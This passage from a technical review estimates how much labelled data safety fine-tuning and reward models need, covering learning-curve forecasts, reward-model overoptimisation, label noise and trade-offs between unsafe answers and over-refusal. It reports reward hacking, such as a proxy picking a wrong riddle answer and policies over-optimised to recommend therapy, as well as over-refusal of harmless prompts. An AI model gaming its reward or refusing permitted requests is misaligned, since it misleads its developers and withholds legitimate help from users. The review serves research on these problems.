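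Other quick measurements were no better than that guess. Predicting from the size of the gradients gave an error of 0.130, and predicting from the model's confidence gave 0.133. Gradient similarity among 32 random examples gave 0.124, so most of the benefit depends on choosing examples that are hard for the model. Labelling fewer examples also increased the error, to 0.103 with 16 examples and 0.121 with four.

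The straight line is a particular problem for the tasks that need the most data. It predicts an area of 0.31 when the gradients are unrelated, but seven of the 30 tasks had smaller areas. It can predict areas that small only if the median pair of gradients conflicts.

Je and Raffel also compared the costs of three ways to buy data. A developer could label all 5,000 examples at once, label in small steps and retrain after each one, or label the forecast number first and add steps only if the model falls short of the target. Any labels beyond those needed to reach the target are surplus.

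| Target, share of human-level performance | All at once: surplus labels | Small steps: extra runs | Forecast first: surplus labels | Forecast first: extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,860 | 3 | 219 | 1 |
| 80% | 3,209 | 4 | 748 | 1 |
| 90% | 2,602 | 5 | 701 | 1 |
| 95% | 1,699 | 5 | 1,115 | 1 |

At the 95% target, the forecast is the cheapest option only if one training run costs between 279 and 584 times as much as one label. If a run costs less than that, labelling in small steps is cheapest because it leaves no surplus labels. If it costs more, labelling everything at once is cheapest because it needs no extra runs. At the 70% target, the range is much wider, from about 110 to 3,641 times the cost of a label.

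The computing time for a small safety fine-tune, such as Li and colleagues' on 2,400 examples, costs far less than 279 labels at $5 each. The forecast would therefore save money mainly where staff time, testing or delays make each extra round expensive.

### Where safety fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

Je and Raffel did not test refusal, over-refusal or resistance to attack. Their closest tasks are ToxicChat, in which the model labels users' prompts as toxic or not, and ANLI, a reasoning test that people wrote to fool a language model. ANLI had the second-smallest area of the 30 tasks, 0.184. This suggests that adversarial data may be hard to learn from, but the evidence is weak because ANLI is unrelated to harmful requests.

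The method assumes that the planner knows the ceiling and that the model reaches it within 5,000 examples. These assumptions can fail, as on ToxicChat, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 88% to 97%, about three-quarters of the way to the assumed ceiling of 100%. Yet a curve drawn from the task's measured area predicts 90% of the improvement at about 2,200 examples. A planner might make the same mistake by assuming that an unsafe rate could fall to zero.

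Some safety curves also keep improving well beyond 5,000 examples. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama 2 7B on different numbers of preference comparisons and then fine-tuned it on maths problems, which can weaken safety training. After the maths training, the model complied with 33% of harmful requests if it had seen 22,500 comparisons and 15% if it had seen 65,600. They used only 100 test requests, and they measured how well safety survived later training, which is a harder target than an ordinary unsafe rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples instead of 2,400 cut a Llama model's unsafe rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 33.1% to 14.9%.

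The curve must also never fall, so when more data made a model worse, Je and Raffel replaced the lower score with the best earlier one. They reasoned that a developer would train on less data. That works for a single score, but a safety planner has to watch several. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on different amounts of TRIDENT-Edge data, no single data size was best for both unsafe responses and over-refusal. Increasing the data from 2,400 to 19,000 examples lowered the unsafe rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 13.4% to 8.8% but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 33.6% to 41.2%.

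Gradient agreement may mislead when the training data are refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient of one refusal example with the average gradient over a set of 256. The main directions of the two gradients overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. The researchers then used one example to repair models whose safety training they had undone. In a Llama model, training on 100 harmful examples had raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and training on a single refusal lowered it to zero. The same repair left a Mistral model at 16.4%, so high agreement did not guarantee a low final rate. The models had already learned to refuse before the damage, so the result is weak evidence about teaching refusal from scratch.

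*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) paired 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones with the same set of refusals, and found that part of the similarity between the gradients came from the refusals' shared wording. Some of the structure in the gradients remained after controlling for this, so the harmful prompts contributed too.

If refusal examples had a score of 0.8, the Llama line would predict that about 80 examples give 80% of the improvement. That might be enough to teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many examples the model needs to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar, such as a question about stealing the spotlight. A planner could calculate the score on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers to borderline prompts, because the gradients of that mixture probably conflict more than those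 of refusals alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether that score predicts an unsafe rate or an over-refusal rate.

The line has to be fitted separately for each base model. A score of 0.35 gives an area of 0.50 for Llama but 0.64 for Mistral 7B, so getting 80% of the improvement takes about 910 examples with Llama and 320 with Mistral. Je and Raffel ran about 200 fine-tunes per model to fit the line, which anyone can reuse for later tasks. When they applied the Llama line to ten new tasks, including four that required written answers, the average error rose from 0.086 to 0.109. In all these experiments, the test examples resembled the training examples, whereas attackers choose prompts that the training data did not cover.

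### TuneAhead predicts the score of a data set already in hand

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a model will score after fine-tuning on a given data set with given training settings. Fourteen of its 24 inputs describe the data, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how surprising the text is to the base model. The other ten come mostly from a trial run of 100 training steps, and include how fast the loss falls and how consistent the gradients are from one step to the next. A LightGBM model learns from past fine-tunes how these inputs relate to the final score.

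The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and SAMSum tests how well it summarizes chats.

| Base model | Test | Fine-tunes collected | Error | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | over 1,300 | 1.47 | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | over 1,300 | 2.17 | 74.8% |
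| Qwen2.5-7B | SAMSum | 450 | 2.67 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | MMLU | 450 | 3.75 | 74.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 400 | 5.02 | 73.3% |

The best competing method had an error of 2.11 points in the first row. Both groups of inputs mattered, since the data descriptions alone gave an error of 3.50 and the trial run alone gave 3.38. However, Luo and colleagues made many of their data sets by altering the same public sources and then split the runs at random. A test run could therefore closely resemble some of the training runs, and errors are likely to be larger for a new kind of data.

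TuneAhead mainly saves computing time. Luo and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached 55% on MMLU, and they could skip about 64% of the full runs while keeping 94.5% of the successful ones. But most of the method's inputs require a finished data set, so a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to order. A developer could use it after each round of collection to judge whether the data so far are worth a full run.

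Luo and colleagues did not test refusal or robustness to attack either, and they warn that their predictor does not assess safety. A version for safety fine-tunes would need hundreds of past runs with measured unsafe and over-refusal rates. An error of 1.47 points is small for an exam score but would be too large for judging whether a model meets a 2% ceiling on its unsafe rate.

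## How many preference comparisons a reward model needs

When developers tune a language model against a reward model, their data forecast has to cover training both models, because a reward model can predict most held-out comparisons correctly and still reward the wrong responses during the language model's training.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If a reward model gives two answers to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

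$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. That chance is 73% if the first response leads by 1 point and 88% if it leads by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs one number. They then train it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising

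$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(y_w \succ y_l)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This is the logistic regression of the clinical formulas without an intercept, with the difference in scores as the log-odds. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

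Giving each answer a single score saves labels. Ten answers to one prompt form 45 pairs, and each answer appears in nine of them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through a toy case in which a reward model needs fewer labels than a method that learns every pair separately, because each score draws on all the comparisons involving that answer. But single scores cannot represent circular preferences, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

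### Why too much optimisation makes answers worse

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$N$ sampling. The language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model they are optimising the policy, and they measure how far it has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

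$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

An unchanged policy has $K$ = 0. For best-of-$N$, the usual formula is $K = \ln N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Developers often cap $K$ or subtract a penalty for it from the reward.

A reward model only approximates the annotators' judgement, so a search for the highest scores also finds answers whose scores are too high by mistake, and a longer search finds more of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons it had labelled.

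One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidate answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and the winner among 30,000 candidates had a good gold score again. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises and then falls. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain over the starting model as

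$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's mistakes erode it. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when $K$ is 6.25 and return to zero when $K$ is 25.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the scores does not explain the fall, because under simple assumptions about the noise the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. In the paper's experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping the optimisation early and gave no better gold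 score at a given $K$.

The same thing happens with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to rate the summaries. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

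In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that many of their policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness. In the red-team conversations, crowdworkers had chosen the *more harmful* of two responses, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to answer a harmful request well. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied that guidance. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead.

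### Early learning curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, every proxy improved with more data. Repeating the same data barely helped. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

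"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" does not give a law for data size. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the proxy reward model's number of parameters, but their relation to the number of comparisons was "not as cleanly described". The data threshold may be part of the reason, since a simple formula cannot easily fit a flat stretch followed by a sharp improvement.

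Accuracy on held-out comparisons followed a more regular pattern. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and gained about 1.1 percentage points per doubling. For helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, each doubling of $D$ adds 1.0 point, close to the figure for summaries. Raising accuracy from 72% to 75% would then take 7.4 times as much data, about 590,000 comparisons instead of 80,000.

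That formula does not cover a mix of helpfulness and red-team comparisons, which a safety fine-tune needs. Bai and colleagues found less predictable trends when they combined the two. Annotator disagreement also limits how meaningful a reward model's accuracy is. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, whereas Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers closely, agreed with them on 77%.

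The gain per doubling also depends on which comparisons a developer uses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public preference sets. PKU-SafeRLHF, which was built for safety, showed the largest average gain, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. On a separate benchmark, adding data often didn't improve results. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every dataset size, and 10,000 of its comparisons did better than 140,000 of Anthropic's.

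### Preference sets with millions of pairs

Newer studies go far beyond the sizes in these early curves. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million comparisons and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them. The value of extra data depended on the test:

- On pairs designed to fool a reward model, for example with a well-written but irrelevant answer, the loss fell along a power law at every model size.
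- On pairs with a demonstrably correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, the largest model improved steadily and the smallest did not improve on any of the six tests.
- On pairs that reflect people's or an AI judge's taste, more data did not reduce the loss for any model. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because their models came to care less about length while some of the judges favoured longer answers.

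Their training loss also dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million comparisons, which no curve fitted to a smaller pilot would have predicted.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward models on three other preference sets and tested how well they recognised the less harmful of two answers. Accuracy was 72.7% with about 7,000 comparisons, 69.7% with 100,000 and 62.9% with 800,000. The sets differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size, but they are a good reason not to judge a preference set by its size.

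Careful selection can make a large set more useful. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small part, and language models guided by those human labels checked most of the rest. Their smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, close to the 71.6 of an older model with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues credit both the amount of data and the selection.

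Changing the method can also reduce the number of pairs needed. The judge model in *CDRRM* (2026) receives written criteria for each comparison, and its accuracy levelled off at about 3,000 training samples. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds information about the strength of each preference. A version based on annotator agreement scored 49.5% with half of the training pairs, while standard Bradley–Terry training needed 70% of them to score 49.0%. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, so using fewer pairs may not reduce the cost of labelling.

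These studies do not establish how much the final policy improves. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that increasing the amount and variety of data improved reward models, but that training a policy against them brought diminishing returns. A planner needs a formula that relates the number of comparisons to the policy's gain, and Gao and colleagues could not find one.

### The square-root-log law

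Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed divergence from the starting model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

Intuitively, more comparisons help the policy learn which answers are good, so it can choose reliably from a larger pool, and its gain grows as slowly as the quality of the best answer in that pool. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.51 better, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 better and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 better. Each tenfold increase helps less than the one before, and for large numbers of draws $m$ the gain approaches $\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

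The full upper bound on the gain is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The proof derives one limit from $K$ and another from $M$.

**The limit from divergence.** The starting model knows nothing about true rewards, so the reward $R$ of its answer is just a random draw with mean $\mu$. A standard inequality states that, for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ for a positive number $t$ and using the formula for a bell curve gives

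$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the bound smallest gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The limit from data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one yields only the average reward $\mu$. Of the compared answers, on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy cannot do better than always picking the best of these. If $Z$ is the best answer's lead over the average, or zero if no compared answer beats it, then

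$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2},$$

because the exponential of a maximum is never larger than the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and again choosing the best $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. Suppose $p$ is 1% and a developer has 10,000 comparisons. The data then allow a gain of at most 3.26 standard deviations. If the developer caps $K$ at 3, the limit is 2.45, and buying more comparisons would not raise it. The developer would have to raise the cap to about 5.3 to make full use of 10,000 comparisons, and to about 7.6 for 100,000.

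Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the bound. To build it, they take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair once and pick the top-ranked answer that suits the prompt, within the divergence budget. For large budgets, the result is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

The theorem describes real reward models only loosely. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A real reward model is useful because it can score prompts and answers that were not in its training data, and $p$ is only a rough stand-in for that ability. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the same formula describes actual training.

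### The test with a simulated annotator

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, had a small chat model write 600 answers to each, and split these into 300 pairs per prompt. The gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

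To measure the gain, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they tried best-of-$N$ at many values of $N$ and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which makes every answer more or less likely according to its proxy score and approximates ideal reinforcement learning. They then fitted lines of the form $a + b f(M)$, with four choices of $f$, to the results at ten training sizes. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each line explains, for four of the ten settings.

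| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is much weaker, especially for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also did not test a curve that levels off, such as a power law with a floor. If the gain has a ceiling, the square-root-log law will eventually overestimate it.

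The results from the smallest training sets also call for caution. Each training step used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the model with the least data had seen only two prompts and taken a single step. Part of the early improvement may come from longer training rather than more information. Gao and colleagues checked for this by repeating their data, but Aouad and colleagues made only one pass through theirs.

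### Noisy labels

For the noisy settings, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The gain still followed the square-root-log curve, but less closely, with $R^2$ values between 0.947 and 0.963, compared with 0.970 to 0.992 for exact labels. The 97% to 99% range in the paper's summary applies only to the exact labels.

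A reversal rate of one in three does limited harm under Bradley–Terry, because most reversals occur in pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little. Careless annotators also get easy pairs wrong. Shen and colleagues simulated this by flipping labels regardless of how close the pair was. They describe reward models as robust until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, but with 30% flipped, their models kept only 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

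Randomly flipped labels mainly reduce a reward model's confidence. If annotators would choose the better answer 90% of the time and 30% of labels are then flipped, the better answer wins only 66% of the recorded comparisons. The ranking is still correct, but the lead over 50% shrinks from 40 points to 16. Flips at this rate reduce any lead to 0.4 times its original size, so detecting the lead in a close pair takes about six times as many labels.

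Collecting more labels does not correct mistakes that annotators share. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Training a reward model on more of these labels would teach it to reward broken links more reliably.

### The price of a further 10%

Under the square-root-log law, data become expensive very quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the square-root term by

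$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{6.40}} \approx 1.40,$$

or 40%. Raising it by a further 10% requires $\ln M$ to grow by a factor of 1.21, from 12.61 to 15.26. That means about 4.2 million comparisons, 14 times as many again. At $5 per label, the cost would rise from $1.5 million to about $21 million. The calculation ignores the fitted intercept $a$. If $a$ is negative, the gain rises by a larger percentage than the square-root term does.

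The choice between $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ makes little difference within the measured range but a large difference beyond it. In the table, both curves pass through the same two points, at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and 100% is the improvement between those points.

| Comparisons | Improvement with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | Improvement with $\ln M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 0% |
| 13,400 | 54% | 50% |
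| 300,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 million | 130% | 137% |
| 30 million | 159% | 174% |
| 300 million | 185% | 211% |

The curves are never more than about 4 points apart inside the range, but they differ by 26 points after a thousandfold extrapolation. The gap is even larger for a planner who starts from a target, since doubling the original improvement would take 150 million comparisons on the $\ln M$ curve and 1.2 billion on the other. As with the two floors that fitted the same pilot, a nearly perfect fit does not determine how many comparisons to order.

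### From average reward to an unsafe rate

The law predicts average reward, but a safety target depends on a small share of bad answers. Suppose one model scores 1.0 on every prompt, and another scores 1.1 on 98% of prompts and −4 on the remaining 2%, where its answers are harmful. Their averages are almost equal, but only the first would meet a 1% ceiling on the unsafe rate. The experiment also did not focus on harmful requests. Its training prompts came from general chatbot use, and about a third were about coding.

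An unsafe rate can also fall much faster than one might expect from the law. In the experiment by Perin and colleagues, using about three times as many comparisons cut the rate of harmful compliance after maths training by more than half. The same increase raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 5%. This result does not contradict the law, because the experiment measured something different, but a planner should not use a predicted gain in reward to predict an unsafe rate.

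The simulated setting was favourable in two other ways. The gold model always applies the same standard, while human annotators disagree and change. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find the best $N$ for each proxy. A developer without access to the true reward would have to pay for extra human ratings to find the best $N$, or risk choosing one that is too small or too large.

However, the law may overstate the number of labels a careful developer needs, because it assumes that the pairs are chosen before anyone knows which answers are good. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 comparisons that each included the best of 16 generated answers gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons drawn from only two answers each, although generating the answers for the smaller set took twice as much computing.

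Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds, using answers from the latest policy. Bai and colleagues tested this with two helpfulness sets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from an early model, and the other also included answers from improved versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set.

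## How many safety examples bring down unsafe answers

Researchers can measure how safety data affects the unsafe rate by running supervised fine-tuning with different numbers of safety examples and counting the unsafe answers. A planner who uses a reward model instead has to guess how a gain in average score will change that rate. In the fine-tuning tests, a few hundred examples usually stop a model from answering most plainly harmful requests. But the same examples can make it refuse harmless requests, and adding more such examples rarely fixes this.

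### From a few hundred examples to 100,000

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each mixture. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from Anthropic's red-team data, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

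Without safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. An automated harmfulness score started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to lower it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall.

The format of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied more often with harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to burglary, than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

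With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated the method with 1,000 safety examples on three newer models. The two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters handled over 90% of harmful prompts safely, and the one with 1.5 billion handled about 75%. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose above 20%.

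*Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this side effect to harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes having very similar gradients throughout the fine-tune. Adding more refusal examples of the same kind therefore raises the refusal rate on both.

Meta ran a much larger test for its *Llama 2* (2023) report. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. As safety data increased, the average safety score rose, the average helpfulness score stayed level, and the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared. Those lowest scores matter most for keeping the unsafe rate under a limit, because they belong to the most unsafe answers. Over-refusal also rose, reaching only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but a much higher rate on 210 borderline ones. Meta's own reward models produced the safety scores, so a planner cannot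 convert the results into unsafe rates.

The two experiments are more alike in the share of safety examples in the training mix than in the number. Bianchi's largest mixture was 9% safety data and Meta's was 10%, though one experiment seems to show that a model needs hundreds of safety examples and the other tens of thousands. Both teams held the amount of ordinary data fixed, so neither experiment shows whether the number or the share matters. A planner who copies a number from a published fine-tune should copy the amount of ordinary data too. Meta later tuned the share rather than the number, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher share than the 70-billion-parameter ones.

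The number of safety examples needed also depends on the training objective. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) trained on harmful answers and penalised the model for producing words similar in meaning to those answers. They needed about one harmful example for every 200 ordinary ones, or 0.5%, compared with the 3% they attribute to Bianchi's recipe. Their training data contained no refusals, and they found that refusals in the data are not the cause of over-refusal.

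### How Less is Safer chose its 2,400 examples

Less is Safer, the data set by Li and colleagues, has 1,200 harmful prompts with safe answers and 1,200 similar but harmless prompts with helpful answers. They chose the prompts in three steps, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or copyright law.

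1. **Find the safety features.** Run safety prompts and general instructions through the model, and keep every feature that the safety prompts activate more often.
2. **Choose prompts one at a time.** At each step, take the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{number of safety features that } x \text{ adds to the set}}{\text{number of words in } x}.$$

3. **Make the harmless half harder.** Start from 1,200 borderline prompts. One model rewrites each prompt until a safety classifier flags it while a judge model still considers it harmless. Another model then writes a helpful answer that avoids any risky part.

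Dividing by word count keeps long prompts from ranking high just because they mention more subjects. A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th because it touched on several risks, while a 212-word prompt that repeated one theme ranked 18,773rd.

### The same number of examples from different sources

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on their own set, on three larger sets, and on random samples of 2,400 examples from each larger set. They used the same training settings every time. The table shows the unsafe rate averaged over six tests and the over-refusal rate over five.

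| Training data | Llama, unsafe | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, unsafe | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
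| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

For the Llama model, training on the full dataset instead of a random sample helped more with WildJailbreak than with TRIDENT-Edge. The full WildJailbreak set cut the unsafe rate from 17.7% to 10.8% but took 109 times as much data. The full TRIDENT-Edge set cut it only from 2.3% to 2.0%, because training on the sample had already removed most unsafe answers.

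The pattern reversed for the Qwen model. Adding the rest of WildJailbreak barely changed the average unsafe rate, while adding the rest of TRIDENT-Edge nearly halved it. A learning curve measured on one base model may therefore be misleading about which data set is worth extending for another.

On these averages too, the source of the examples mattered more than the number. At 2,400 examples, the Llama model's unsafe rate was almost eight times as high with WildJailbreak as with TRIDENT-Edge.

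Less is Safer did not give the lowest unsafe rate on either model, but it led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Li and colleagues rank the data sets by an F1 score that combines both goals. A planner with separate limits on unsafe answers and over-refusal could rank them differently. If the Qwen model's unsafe rate had to stay below 6%, Less is Safer would fail and 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge would pass, though with more than twice the over-refusal.

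On Llama, the F1 ranking also depends on one of the five over-refusal tests, FalseReject. Less is Safer did especially well on that test, and Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting step on the project that supplies it. Without FalseReject, the full WildJailbreak set would have the higher F1 score on Llama, 82.4 to 79.5, though Less is Safer would still lead on Qwen. The shared settings may also have lowered WildJailbreak's scores, because they left out the ordinary instructions that its original recipe mixes in.

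### A forecast from the first three sizes

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge to decide how many harmful prompts to include. They measured the unsafe rate on 2,000 other prompts from the same set, and over-refusal on 500 rewritten borderline prompts. Their results can be used to test a forecast after the fact.

Suppose a planner had stopped at 1,000 examples and fitted a power law without a floor to the logarithms of the first three results. The fitted curve, in percent, is

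$$\text{unsafe rate}(n) \approx 1.07\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{-1.95}.$$

| Safety examples | Unsafe rate, measured | Unsafe rate, fitted curve | Over-refusal, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 2.89% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 1.65% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 1.07% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 0.75% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 0.55% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 0.43% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 0.34% | 12.2% |

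The forecast unsafe-answer rate for 1,800 examples is 0.34%, half the measured rate. The curve puts a target of 0.70% at about 1,240 examples, but it actually took 1,600. With 1,240, the rate would probably have been near 0.85%. That is only three more unsafe answers in 2,000 than the target allows, a difference that chance could easily produce.

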